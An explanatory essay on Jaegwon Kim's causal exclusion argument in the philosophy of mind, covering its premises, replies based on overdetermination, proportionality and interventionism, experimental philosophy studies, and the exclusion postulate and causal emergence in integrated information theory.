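# Kim's causal exclusion argument and whether the mental states of AI systems are causes

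## What is Kim's exclusion argument, and why believe its premises?

The causal exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind is about whether mental states cause anything. Its best-known defender is Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019), a Korean-American philosopher who developed it in papers and books from 1989 onwards. Kim reasoned that if physical causes are enough to produce everything a body does, and mental states are not physical states, then beliefs, desires and sensations have nothing left to cause. The reasoning applies to any thinking thing made of matter, whether animal or machine.

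The worry about how the mind can cause physical events is older than Kim. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed Descartes in the 1640s on how an immaterial soul could move a body. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, notes that philosophers usually credit the modern argument to Norman Malcolm, who used it in 1968 to argue that reasons cannot cause actions. Kim thought it was a mistake to give up the claim that they can.

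A woman wants a drink of water and reaches for a glass. If someone asks her why her arm moved, she will say she wanted a drink. A physiologist will mention neurons firing in the motor cortex, signals passing down the spinal cord, and muscle fibres contracting. In daily life, people don't usually see a conflict between the two answers.

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or wholly depends on the physical. On the simplest physicalist account, the wish is identical to a brain state. Several philosophers defended this identity theory in the 1950s and 1960s, but an objection Hilary Putnam raised in 1967 turned many against it. His objection was based on multiple realisation, the possibility that many different lower-level states produce the same higher-level state. A human and an octopus may both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common, so pain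 cannot be identical to one particular kind of neural activity. This objection gave rise to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to them.

Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. In the strong form that Kim used, anything with a mental property also has a physical property that guarantees the mental one, so anything else with that physical property must have the same mental property. The physical property is the physical basis of the mental property on that occasion (Kim's term is "supervenience base"). The woman's wish for water has its physical basis in her brain, and someone else in exactly the same physical state would want water too.

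### The argument in two stages

Kim gives the fullest version of his argument in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct it line by line in *The “Supervenience Argument”*. Let M be the wish for water and M* the decision, a moment later, to pick up the glass. Suppose that M causes M*.

Stage one concerns how M could cause M*. M* has a physical basis, P*, and once P* occurs, M* must occur, whatever came before. So there seem to be two answers to why M* happened, that M caused it and that P* guaranteed it. To resolve the tension he saw between these answers, Kim concluded that M causes M* by causing P*. Similarly, someone who wants to make a painting look gloomier has to change the paint. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see the tension, though they do not challenge the step. If the step is correct, no mental state can cause another without causing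 something physical.

The second stage of the argument concerns whether M can cause P*. M has its own physical basis, P. Since P guarantees M, and M is assumed to cause P*, P also seems to be a sufficient cause of P*. So P* has two candidate causes, and multiple realisation implies that they are distinct. Kim then applied the exclusion principle, according to which an event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at that time unless it is overdetermined, meaning that it has two or more separate causes, each sufficient alone. He denied that M and P are separate in that way, so one of them must be rejected as a cause. Causal closure is the principle that any physical event that has a cause at a time has a sufficient physical cause at that time. If P were rejected, closure would supply another physical cause, so M must be rejected instead. M therefore does not cause P*. Since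 M could cause M* only by causing P*, it does not cause M* either.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri observe that closure isn't needed in this version. The claim that P causes P* was derived from the supposition that M causes P*, so exclusion is already enough to show that the supposition leads to a contradiction. Closure is needed in Kim's alternative ending, where he infers directly from it that P* has a physical cause.

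Stage two is enough when the effect is the movement of the arm. Raatikainen stresses that the basic exclusion argument concerns mental causes of physical effects, and that the part about M* is an extension that needs supervenience. The premises are listed below with the positions that reject them.

| Premise | In the example | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | The wish is not identical to a brain state | Identity theorists and other reductive physicalists, including Kim for beliefs and desires |
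| Supervenience | Her physical state guarantees her wish | Dualists who think a physical duplicate could lack a mind |
| Causal closure | The arm's movement has a sufficient physical cause | Interactionists |
| Exclusion principle | That cause leaves no room for a distinct one | Many non-reductive physicalists, who reject the principle or reinterpret causation |
| No general overdetermination | Her actions do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes | Philosophers who accept two causes for every action |
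| Mental causation | The wish moves the arm | Epiphenomenalists |

Interactionism is the dualist view that non-physical mental states cause physical events and are caused by them. Something is epiphenomenal if it has a cause but no effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains the difference using the example of a stubbed toe. Interactionists and epiphenomenalists agree that the injury stimulates nerve fibres and that this stimulation causes pain. Interactionists add that the pain causes annoyance, which causes something further in the brain. Epiphenomenalists hold that the pain causes nothing, and that the person would have hopped and sworn without it.

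A dualist gains little by rejecting only supervenience, because the argument about the arm does not use it and depends mainly on exclusion and closure.

### The exclusion principle

Kim called the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth" (quoted in Raatikainen), meaning that it is all but true by definition. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri suspect that it appeals to people because it sounds like a tautology: an event has at most one sufficient cause unless it has more than one. The principle can exclude causes only if "overdetermination" means something narrower than having more than one sufficient cause.

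*Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) collects Kim's examples of overdetermination from a decade of papers: a fire that faulty wiring and a lightning strike both start, and a man whom two assassins shoot dead. In each case, two independent chains of events lead to the same effect, and either would have produced it alone. Kim argued in 1989 that the wish and the brain state do not overdetermine the action in this way. If they did, then without the brain state the wish would still have occurred and would have moved the arm by itself, as if by telekinesis, which would violate closure. He also found it "at best extremely odd" that every single action should have two distinct causes. Beakley, following a suggestion of Ned Block's, takes Kim's complaint to be about systematic overdetermination, not occasional cases like the two assassins.

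The argument also depends on the meaning of "sufficient". Kim often wrote of "complete" causes, and Beakley considers taking a complete cause to be the whole set of factors that contribute to an effect. An effect can then have only one complete cause, by definition, but the principle excludes nothing, because the wish may be one of the factors. Kim needs "complete cause" to mean a sufficient condition. In that sense an effect can have two complete causes, and it takes an argument to show that one of them is not really a cause. Kim argued that the wish and its physical basis are too closely tied to be independent causes, as two assassins would be. His critics agree that the two are closely tied, but conclude from this that they do not compete.

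### Causal closure and the evidence for it

Closure comes in two strengths, and arguments about the mind often slide between them.

- Weak closure: if a physical event has a cause at time t, it has a sufficient physical cause at t.
- Strong closure: every cause of a physical event is itself physical.

Kim relied on the weak form because adopting the strong form would be "like starting your argument with mind-body causation already ruled out". Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that only the strong form is a closure principle in the usual technical sense.

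Weak closure by itself does not rule out non-physical mental causes. Suppose that neural firing P suffices for the arm's movement and that the wish, a distinct and non-physical event, also causes it. Weak closure holds because the movement has a sufficient physical cause, but strong closure fails because it also has a non-physical one. The exclusion principle and the premise that this is not overdetermination together rule out the wish as a cause, since the movement already has a sufficient cause. Adding these two premises to weak closure yields strong closure, so a dualist can accept weak closure without contradiction as long as he rejects one of them.

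Conservation laws, a traditional reason to believe even the weak form of closure, give it little support. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued that if a soul pushed on the brain, energy or momentum would appear from nowhere. Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, calls this argument far too hasty. He borrows his answer from David Papineau, himself a leading defender of closure. Conservation of energy constrains how forces operate but leaves open which forces there are. Gravity slows a ball on its way up and restores its speed on its way down. A mental force that likewise returned whatever energy it took would break no conservation law. An interactionist can add that energy stays constant only in a system that nothing outside acts on, and that a brain influenced by a mind is not such a system.

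Physiology provides stronger evidence. Papineau's 2001 essay *The Rise of Physicalism* makes a largely historical case. Many nineteenth-century scientists took special vital or mental forces seriously. During the twentieth century, biochemists and neurophysiologists studied the processes inside living cells in increasing detail and found no such forces. For example, in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre by the flow of sodium and potassium ions across its membrane. A mental force that moved limbs would first have to move some matter in the brain, so somewhere ions or molecules would behave in ways that their physical surroundings do not explain.

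This argument relies on nobody having found something, so its strength depends on how hard people have looked. Nobody has followed every ion in the brain of a person deciding to reach for a glass. A slight push at a few synapses might be enough to change a decision, and it would be very hard to detect. Goff complains that philosophers often state closure but very rarely defend it, and that even Papineau's essay treats the empirical support in little detail.

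Justin Tiehen, himself a physicalist, raises another doubt in *Grounding Causal Closure*. He believes that closure is true but thinks that our justification for it rests entirely on our prior justification for physicalism. He argues that true closure principles are easy to construct. For example, he owns no harmonica, so every physical event that has a cause has a cause other than his harmonica. No one could use that principle to discover that he owns no harmonica, because they would have to know that already to know the principle is true. If closure is like this, then it follows from physicalism, and we can't use it to find out that physicalism is true.

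The natural reply to Tiehen is to cite the physiological record. Hodgkin and Huxley did not need to be physicalists to measure ion currents, and an interactionist can check their measurements. The record supports an induction from well-studied cells to whole brains. That makes closure reasonable to assume for the woman's arm, though it is less secure than the conservation laws people often cite for it.

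### Frankish on closure

The philosopher Keith Frankish uses closure against a different opponent, which he calls radical realism. Radical realists, who include dualists, hold that experiences really have private felt qualities and that these qualities are beyond the reach of ordinary science. Frankish's attack on this view is part of his case for illusionism, of which he is the main current advocate. Illusionism is the theory that experiences only seem to have such qualities, because introspection misrepresents them.

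Common sense holds that feelings such as pain and pleasure affect us because of how they feel. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, argues that radical realists cannot easily keep this belief. He writes that non-physical properties can have no effects in a world "closed under causation, as ours appears to be", and that the sciences of the mind give no independent reason to posit exotic physical processes. The dualist must therefore accept either that non-physical experience violates causal closure or that it has no effects.

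Getting from closure to "no effects" requires either the strong form of closure or the weak form together with the exclusion principle and a ban on systematic overdetermination. Goff sets out the argument in numbered steps and notes that it relies on such a ban.

Frankish made a related argument in his 2019 *Aeon* essay on consciousness as an illusion. According to the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, who rebutted the essay in *The sincere art of obfuscation*, Frankish rejects property dualism, the view that the brain has irreducible felt qualities in addition to its physical properties, because the extra qualities would do nothing in a causally closed world. In a later interview, *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová 2022), he says that if consciousness is physical, it can have physical effects and natural selection can give it a function. He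 calls physicalism a working hypothesis. Illusionism would face decisive counterevidence, he says, if researchers found reactions they could not explain without real and causally potent felt qualities, but he thinks this extremely unlikely.

An interactionist will accept the first half of the choice and say that closure is false. Goff has given interactionists most of what they need for this, but he is a Russellian monist, and his own solution keeps closure. He thinks physics and neuroscience describe only what a brain state does, and the felt quality of hunger may be what that state is in itself. The feeling then has effects because the brain state has them. Frankish (2016) concedes in *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to critics, that a view of this kind need not contradict science, but adds that "interactionism is a different matter". Against Goff, he objects instead that positing such hidden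 natures is superfluous and yields no predictions.

Kastrup, an idealist who holds that the world consists entirely of experience, objects more broadly that Frankish presupposes physicalism. On his reading, Frankish's argument includes the step that our experiences are reducible to the brain, which is the point in dispute. All the alternatives Frankish considers also assume that non-experiential things exist. Kastrup would also be much more cautious about closure, since quantum events are undetermined at the microscopic level and laboratory experiments may screen out unknown kinds of influence.

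The charge of circularity fails against weak closure, because someone can accept weak closure and reject physicalism. Epiphenomenalists about the mind do both, and Raatikainen remarks that even opponents of physicalism may find the principle plausible. Quantum indeterminacy doesn't give critics of closure much help either. A defender can restate closure so that earlier physical events fix the chances of later ones, and a mind that shifted those chances would still be an exception to physics. Kastrup's objection from idealism is stronger. If the physical world is itself a pattern in experience, then experience is not outside the physical world, and an argument that assumes it is will not persuade him. Tiehen raises the more serious form of the circularity complaint by asking where our confidence in closure comes from.

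Frankish and Kim also mean different things by "physical". Frankish applies the word to any property that is identical with microphysical properties or realised in them. A wish for water that different brains produce in different ways is physical by that standard, so closure does not rule it out as a cause. His argument is therefore aimed at dualists, not at non-reductive physicalists. Kim used the word more narrowly. For him, a mental property that depends on the brain but is not identical with or reducible to anything in it is not a physical cause, much as the dualist's soul is not. He therefore directed the argument at his fellow physicalists, most of whom had thought that supervenience was enough for physicalism.

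### What Kim concluded

Kim believed that wishes do have effects. In the 2005 book he treats the argument as a reason to deny that mental states are distinct from physical states, and he proposes to do so by functional reduction. The first step is to define something by its causal role. A gene, for example, is whatever in an organism passes on heritable characteristics. Scientists then look for what fills the role, in this case DNA, and explain how it does so. Wanting water is, roughly, being in a state that lack of water tends to produce and that leads a person to reach for a glass she believes contains water. If a certain neural state plays that role in the woman, then her wanting water on this occasion consists in her being in that neural state. The wish then has exactly the causal powers of the neural state, so the two do not compete as causes.

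Kim's view still allows multiple realisation. But if wanting water is one neural state in a human and something quite different in an octopus, the two desires have different causal powers, and Kim accepted that "wanting water" then does not name a single kind of cause across species. He also had no finished definition of belief or desire, but he was optimistic because he thought a creature that matched us in all its behaviour and in the causal organisation behind it could hardly fail to have beliefs and desires.

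Kim thought that felt qualities, by contrast, resist functional reduction. Injury causes pain, and pain causes wincing and avoidance, but this description of pain's causal role seems to leave out how pain feels. Similarly, two people might sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones equally well even if red looks to one of them as green looks to the other, and no definition by causal role would capture the difference. Kim concluded that felt qualities are distinct from their physical basis and so, by his own argument, cause nothing. On his account, the woman's wish for water causes her arm to move, but the way her thirst feels does not. He exempted the similarities and differences among felt qualities, because a person who can tell red from green shows it in what she does. Frankish denies that felt qualities without effects exist. Kim accepted them as a small remainder that physicalism does not cover,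 and called his position physicalism or something near enough.

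## Can a mental state be a cause without being identical to its physical basis?

Kim counted the wish for water as a cause by reducing it to a neural state. Non-reductive physicalists want to count it as a cause without reducing it, either by rejecting the exclusion principle outright or by arguing that Kim used the wrong concept of causation.

### Overdetermination

In 2003 the philosopher Karen Bennett proposed a test for overdetermination. If M and P overdetermine an effect, two statements should both be true:

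- If M had occurred without P, the effect would still have occurred.
- If P had occurred without M, the effect would still have occurred.

Kim's two assassins pass the test. Now let M be the woman's wish and P its physical basis. The second statement concerns what her arm would have done if the brain state had occurred without the wish. Given supervenience, that is impossible. Logicians usually count a conditional as true when its "if" clause is impossible, but such truth is empty, since "if P had occurred without M, her arm would have turned to stone" is true for the same reason. As Raatikainen explains, Bennett requires both statements to be true in more than this empty sense, so the wish and its basis fail the test. Bennett concludes that a non-reductive physicalist can reject the exclusion principle, because the movement has two sufficient causes without being overdetermined.

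A dualist who accepts closure cannot give this reply. He thinks the brain state could have occurred without the wish, so for him the second statement is not empty, and closure gives him reason to think it true.

Kim thought the close tie between the wish and its basis created the problem. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), he argued that a property of this kind gets all its causal powers from its basis, and that crediting it with any more is "tantamount to belief in magic". Árnadóttir and Crane, in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, accept that the wish has no extra powers but deny that a cause needs any. They give the example of a copper statue and the lump of copper it is made of. Many philosophers think these are two things, since hammering the lump flat would destroy only the statue. If someone lowers the statue into a tub, the statue and the lump both cause the water to rise, although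 the statue adds nothing to the lump's power to displace water.

The statue example shows that a lack of extra powers is no evidence of identity, which is all Árnadóttir and Crane need to show, though it won't persuade philosophers who think that the statue is the lump. Kim is left without an argument for his principle, but this doesn't prove that wishes cause anything.

Bennett's test also has a problem, because it assumes that the neural state that moves the arm guarantees the wish. Many philosophers think that what a person wants depends partly on her surroundings. Her wish is about water, for example, partly because she has lived among water. If so, the same neural state could occur without that wish, and the second statement is no longer empty. Brad Weslake raises this problem in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024), and points out that most non-reductive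 physicalists hold theories of mind that lead to it.

### Does exclusion spread to the other sciences?

Kim's argument uses no premise specific to minds. Thomas Bontly argued in 2002 that if it works at all, it also works against the properties that biologists and chemists study, which depend on physics much as wishes depend on neurons. Ned Block added in 2003 that physics may have no bottom level, with every layer of matter resting on a smaller one. The exclusion argument would then assign the causal power of each level to the one below it, without end, and no level would have any. Bontly and Block both meant these objections as signs that something is wrong with the argument.

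In his 2003 reply to Block, Kim distinguished two things that people call "levels". One is size, from atoms to molecules to cells to animals. A ten-kilogram table can crush a box that none of its atoms could crush, and its mass does not compete with theirs as a cause, because the mass of the whole table is not a property of any atom. The other is the relation between a role and whatever fills it, such as a wish and its neural basis, which both belong to the same person. Kim thought exclusion applies only to this second relation. He also argued that a large object's property may be identical to its having a certain microscopic structure, in which case causal power cannot drain from one to the other, because they are the same property.

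This answer protects the causal role of the table's mass, but it does much less for biology. Something is a heart or a predator because it fills a certain role, and very different structures can fill that role. The role and the structure belong to the same organ or animal, so the heart faces the same exclusion problem as the wish. Kim could reduce hearts as he reduced genes and desires, but he would have to accept that "heart" does not name a single kind of cause across species. Weslake sides with Bontly, arguing that biological facts add nothing to the prediction of an event once we have a full physical description, just as mental facts add nothing once we have a full biological one. A thorough reductionist can still keep Kim's argument, but only by accepting substantial consequences for biology as well as for the mind.

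### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a pigeon gives a more direct reason to doubt that the lower-level property is always the cause. A trainer teaches the pigeon to peck at anything red. She then shows it something scarlet, and it pecks. Being scarlet guarantees being red, so by Kim's reasoning the object's redness should play no part in causing the peck. Yet the bird would have pecked at crimson too, and it would not have pecked at green. Yablo thought that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning just specific enough to account for it. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the exact shade made no difference, and "coloured" is not specific enough. Likewise, the woman would probably still have reached for the glass if a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, so her wish seems a better candidate for the cause than the exact neural state.

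Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this idea into a formal result in 2009. On their definition, a property makes a difference to an effect if, in the possible situations most like the actual one, the effect occurs when the property is present and does not occur when it is absent. Suppose the wish makes a difference to the reaching. If the exact neural state P were absent, then in the most similar situations a slightly different neural state might give her the same wish, and she would still reach. In that case P makes no difference to the reaching, and the wish excludes its own physical basis as a difference-maker.

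The result holds only if the effect is insensitive to how the brain realises the wish. If even the smallest change in P would have stopped her arm while she still wanted water, then P makes a difference as well, and neither the wish nor P excludes the other.

P could be enough for the movement and still not be its cause. Raatikainen cites Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, but the pills make no difference to that.

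P is not as irrelevant as the pills, however. James Woodward, who developed the leading version of the difference-making approach, objects that brains don't always have another state that would take P's place, and that the answer depends on what P is compared with. Replacing P with the neural state of a woman fast asleep, for example, does stop the arm. Raatikainen, who defends a version of List and Menzies's argument, agrees that P fails to make a difference only when compared with its mere absence. The result refutes the claim that a physical basis always excludes what depends on it, but it doesn't establish that the dependent state excludes its basis.

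Raatikainen also applies this to closure, arguing that if a cause must be something whose absence would make a difference to the effect, some movements have a sufficient physical condition but no physical cause. He does not mean that anything non-physical exerts a force on the brain.

### Interventionism

According to interventionism, set out in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y if a suitable manipulation of X would change Y. The manipulation must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must be independent of Y's other causes. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, in another chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, imagines someone who always takes her pills with a large glass of water. One of the pills is useless, but dehydration can cause headaches, so her headache often goes away after she takes the pill with water. To find out whether the pill works, an experimenter has to change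 whether she takes it while holding the water fixed.

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that this requirement rules out mental causes:

1. To test whether the wish causes the movement, someone must change the wish while holding fixed any cause that acts on the movement by another route.
2. The physical basis of the wish is such a cause.
3. Given supervenience, nobody can change the wish without changing its basis.
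4. So no suitable manipulation of the wish is possible, and by Woodward's definition it causes nothing.

The argument does not need closure, and it applies to anything that supervenes on something else.

Woodward amended the account in 2015. A manipulation of the wish may now also change its basis, and the experimenter holds fixed only causes that are not tied to the wish by supervenience or definition. This matches scientific practice. A botanist can test whether a plant grows better when more than 70 millimetres of rain falls in a month, even though she cannot move rainfall across that threshold while keeping the exact amount the same. Baumgartner objected in a 2018 paper that if every manipulation of the wish also manipulates its basis, no experiment could favour the view that both are causes over the view that only the basis is.

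Hoffmann-Kolss found a technical problem in the amendment. In the example of the useless pill, we can define a new variable that records whether the pill and the water match, meaning that the woman takes both or neither. The water and this new variable together determine whether she took the pill, so by the formal definition the pill supervenes on the pair. Because the water belongs to that pair, the amended rule no longer requires holding it fixed, and the useless pill may count as a cure. Hoffmann-Kolss shows that banning such artificial variables by a formal rule only leads to more complicated examples.

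Weslake avoids the problem by refusing to mix levels in this way. He allows two variables into the same causal model only if each can be set independently of the other. A wish and a brain state that guarantees it cannot meet this condition, so they never share a model. A manipulation of the wish therefore need not be independent of the brain state, because it has to be independent only of causes that could share a model with the wish. This condition does not help the dualist either. If the wish and the brain state can vary independently, as the dualist thinks, both belong in one model, and closure then leaves the wish with no effect.

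Hoffmann-Kolss considers Weslake's solution technically better than Woodward's, but it requires a firm distinction between what the laws of nature guarantee and what is necessary in a stronger sense. Under the laws of nature, a pendulum's length determines how long each swing takes. If that relation counted as necessary in the stronger sense, the length could not be a cause of the timing. She adds that life scientists have good reasons to build models that include both a thing and what it depends on. She thinks interventionists will need a substantial theory of which properties are natural, or of which facts hold in virtue of others, to make sense of these models.

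Some critics think that interventionism also undermines Kim's premises. Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi claim that causal closure cannot be stated in terms of manipulation. But Weslake states a version in which, roughly, every event has a model containing only physical variables where some physical cause is sufficient for it, and adding mental variables never makes that cause insufficient. If this version captures the intended premise, interventionists cannot dismiss closure as meaningless and have to reject exclusion instead.

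Weslake thinks they are entitled to reject it, but he ends with a difficulty for his own side. Suppose again that the wish depends on both a neural state and the woman's surroundings. Changing only the surroundings may change the wish, but the arm moves just as before. If the surroundings stay fixed, changing the wish requires changing the neural state, and the arm may then move differently. An interventionist needs only one model in which the wish makes a difference to count it as a cause.

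The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. What its symbols mean depends on its physical states and on how people interpret them. If the interpretation stays fixed, the meanings can change only if the physical states change, which may alter the display. So the meanings should count as causes of the display, but Weslake, following Michael Rescorla, holds that they are not. Interventionists cannot dismiss every case with this structure, because air has the same relation to oxygen when someone strikes a match, and air is a cause of the flame. They still need to explain why wishes are like the air and not like the calculator's meanings.

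### What lay people think

Kim said his argument arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested this claim on US participants recruited online. They used invented plants and rocks instead of minds, because many people are dualists about the mind.

In one story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get arteritis, a harmless condition in which small tears form in their arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy, round molecules that crack the artery walls by bumping into them. Others read that yorgis come in two kinds, one with the heavy molecules and one with sharp molecules that cut the walls. In the second version, being a yorgi is multiply realised. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of heavy molecules and gets arteritis.

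In the first experiment, 68 participants had to say whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules. People who read about one kind of yorgi mostly chose the molecules, and those who read about two kinds showed no clear preference. Multiple realisation therefore made people less likely to choose the molecules, but it should have made them more likely to if Kim were right about ordinary intuitions.

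The second experiment let its 322 participants say that both answers were true, and between 60 and 91 per cent did so, depending on the version. Asking what "physically produced" the arteritis did not make Kim's answer significantly more popular. When there were two kinds, people were more likely to say that only being a yorgi mattered, as List and Menzies would expect, but this was still a minority view.

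The third experiment, with 218 participants, gave Kim some support. This time arteritis also came in two forms. Heavy molecules stretched the arteries, while sharp ones made tiny holes. Participants again most often answered "both" when Blanchard and colleagues asked what caused the arteritis. But when asked what caused the holes, between 62 and 73 per cent of those who had read about two kinds of yorgi chose the molecules alone.

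Kim's original argument concerns a physical effect, the movement of an arm, so the question about the holes is the closest to it. But proportionality also predicts that people would choose the molecules, because being a yorgi did not guarantee holes. A yorgi of the other kind would have stretched the arteries instead. People may have chosen the molecules for that reason, without thinking that one sufficient cause rules out another. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and stories were limited, and that people might answer differently about a property with very many possible bases. Even so, Kim can't assume that ordinary speakers already accept his principle.

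### Production or difference-making

These disputes rest on two views of what a cause is. On the production view, a cause brings about its effect through a continuous physical process, for example by passing on energy or momentum. On the difference-making view, the effect depends on the cause, so that changing the cause would change the effect. Kim sometimes claimed that his argument works on either view, but in later work he relied on the production view. According to Raatikainen, Kim wrote in 2007 that we care about mental causation because we care about human agency, and that agency requires production.

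If a cause must produce its effect, exclusion is easy to believe. The neurons pass signals to the muscles, and the wish adds no energy of its own. However, it is hard to explain on this production view which properties of a cause matter. Raatikainen repeats an example of Christopher Hitchcock's in which a billiard cue gives the ball both momentum and a spot of blue chalk. Only the momentum affects where the ball goes. The natural way to show this is to point out that the ball would have rolled the same way without the chalk, which is a claim about difference-making. The production view also doesn't fit the case of the woman's arm well. The energy that lifts her arm comes from chemical stores in the muscle, and the nerve signal only triggers its release. A strict test of energy transfer would therefore cast doubt on whether the brain state is a cause, as well as the wish.

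Switching to difference-making does not fully settle the question. An epiphenomenalist can agree that the woman's arm would have stayed still if she had not wanted water, because the brain state behind the wish would then have been absent too. In 1998 Kim asked defenders of mental causation to explain what makes such statements true and why they show that the wish is a cause. Woodward and Weslake answer much of this, since they can say which manipulations count and why nobody needs to hold the brain state fixed. Their answer is enough for a therapist who wants to know whether changing a patient's beliefs will change his behavior, but it would not have satisfied Kim, who thought that a person acts only if her wish itself helps to produce the movement.

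## How does integrated information theory use exclusion, and what follows for conscious computers?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. It identifies causes by the difference they make, and it has its own exclusion rule. Kim's principle always favours the physical basis over the mental state, but under IIT's rule a large system can count as the cause instead of the neurons that make it up.

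Tononi and his colleagues start with features that they think every experience must have, such as being a single whole with definite limits, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) defines physical existence as having cause-effect power, the ability both to produce effects and to undergo them. A conscious system must have this power over itself, and must have it as one system.

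They measure this by dividing the system into parts on paper and replacing the signals that cross the cut with random noise. Suppose the system's present state leads to a certain next state with probability p, and the cut lowers this to q. The loss is p × log₂(p/q), so a fall from 1 to 1/2 is a loss of 1 unit. They make a similar calculation for the system's previous state, take the smaller of the two losses, and use the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it breaks. The loss from that cut is the system's integrated information, written φs. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero, and the parts do not form a single system.

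### The exclusion postulate

Many overlapping groups of neurons in one brain will have some integrated information. According to the exclusion postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated cause-effect power is conscious. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' small networks, unit A has integrated information (φs) of 0.04 on its own, A and B together have 0.17, and A, B and C together have 0.13. Only the pair counts as a conscious system, even though the trio is integrated too. The pair's experience would be extremely slight.

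In early versions of the theory, the exclusion postulate rested on an appeal to simplicity. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, quotes the rule as "do not unnecessarily multiply causes". Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, quotes Tononi's 2015 remark that the extra overlapping structures "would make no further difference". This is close to Kim's objection that a mental cause has nothing left to contribute. But as Moon points out, a rule against unnecessary causes only requires us to accept as few as possible, which may still be more than one.

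In IIT 4.0 the postulate depends on a "principle of maximal existence", according to which "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues argue that if some units count as one entity because they have the highest φs, then a lower φs is a reason to deny that an overlapping set is an entity. This principle selects the set with the highest φs, but it does not show that only one of the overlapping sets can be an entity. They rely on introspection to show that. A person waking in her bedroom sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, and she does not see the wall behind her head. Blackmon replies that this shows only what one subject experiences. If a second subject shared most of her brain, she would not find it by introspection.

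Albantakis and colleagues do not mention Kim in their main text, and their postulate compares different things from his principle. Kim asked whether a mental state or its physical basis causes an effect, and he always concluded that the physical basis does. They ask which of several overlapping systems exists as a conscious entity. The answer depends on φs, which may be highest at the scale of single neurons, groups of neurons or something else. They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kim, that only what exists in this sense can truly cause, and so we, not our neurons, cause our willed actions.

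Kim also exempted wholes and their parts, such as a table and its atoms, from his principle. IIT's postulate applies to such cases, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### Can a larger scale have more causal power?

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi argued in 2013 that describing a system in larger units can capture more causation than describing it in smaller ones. They called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is how much an experimenter learns about a system's next state by setting its present state at random, with each possible present state equally likely.

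Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, each with a probability of 1/3. It never leaves the fourth.

- In the detailed description, all four next states are equally likely overall, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state leaves log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, in three cases out of four and none in the other, an average of 1.19. Effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.
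- Now treat the first three states as a single state, "moving", and call the fourth "still". Moving always leads to moving, and still to still. The present state removes all the uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes, so effective information is 1 bit.

The larger-scale description seems to have more causal power, but the comparison changes the experiment as well as the description. Giving "moving" and "still" equal chances means choosing the fourth state half the time and each of the others one time in six. If the experimenter uses those probabilities in the detailed description, it also yields 1 bit, the most that either description can yield. Grouping the states removes uninformative noise but adds no causal power. In a 2017 paper, Hoel compared a good higher-level description to a code that makes full use of a noisy channel. That is a reason to prefer the higher-level description,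 but it does not show that the smaller scale lacks anything.

Effective information measures how well one state determines the next, whereas IIT's own measure, φs, also depends on the effect of cutting the system into parts. The objection is still relevant to IIT because Albantakis and colleagues also give every possible state equal weight. They argue that how much a system exists for itself cannot depend on how often an observer finds it in each state. A critic can answer that weights that are equal at one scale are unequal at another, so a rise in φs after grouping may need the same scrutiny.

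Baxendale and Mindt (2018) argue that causal emergence cannot rescue IIT from Kim's problem because the reasoning is circular. IIT's supporters define information by the causal difference something makes, then measure causal power by information, so a higher score at the larger scale is not independent evidence of more causation at that scale. Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, lists this charge among the open disputes about the theory. Baxendale and Mindt recommend that IIT adopt interventionism and stop talking about cause-effect power. But interventionism would let both large-scale and small-scale states be causes, whereas the exclusion postulate requires that only one of them be selected.

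Large-scale causes can also be defended without effective information. Sánchez-Cañizares describes a 2021 example from Matteo Grasso and colleagues. A frog has one neuron that detects bugs on its left and another that detects bugs on its right, and it jumps on whichever bug it sees. A large predator sets off both neurons, and the frog leaps over it. Grasso and colleagues say that the two neurons firing together are a cause in their own right. If we counted only single neurons as causes, we could not distinguish this frog from two one-neuron frogs that sit side by side and escape by luck.

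Sánchez-Cañizares answers that a reductionist can count the wiring as well as the neurons, and the wiring differs between the two cases. Kim could say the same, as his reply to Block suggests. The example shows that predicting what each neuron does differs from identifying what caused the leap, but Kim did not need to deny that.

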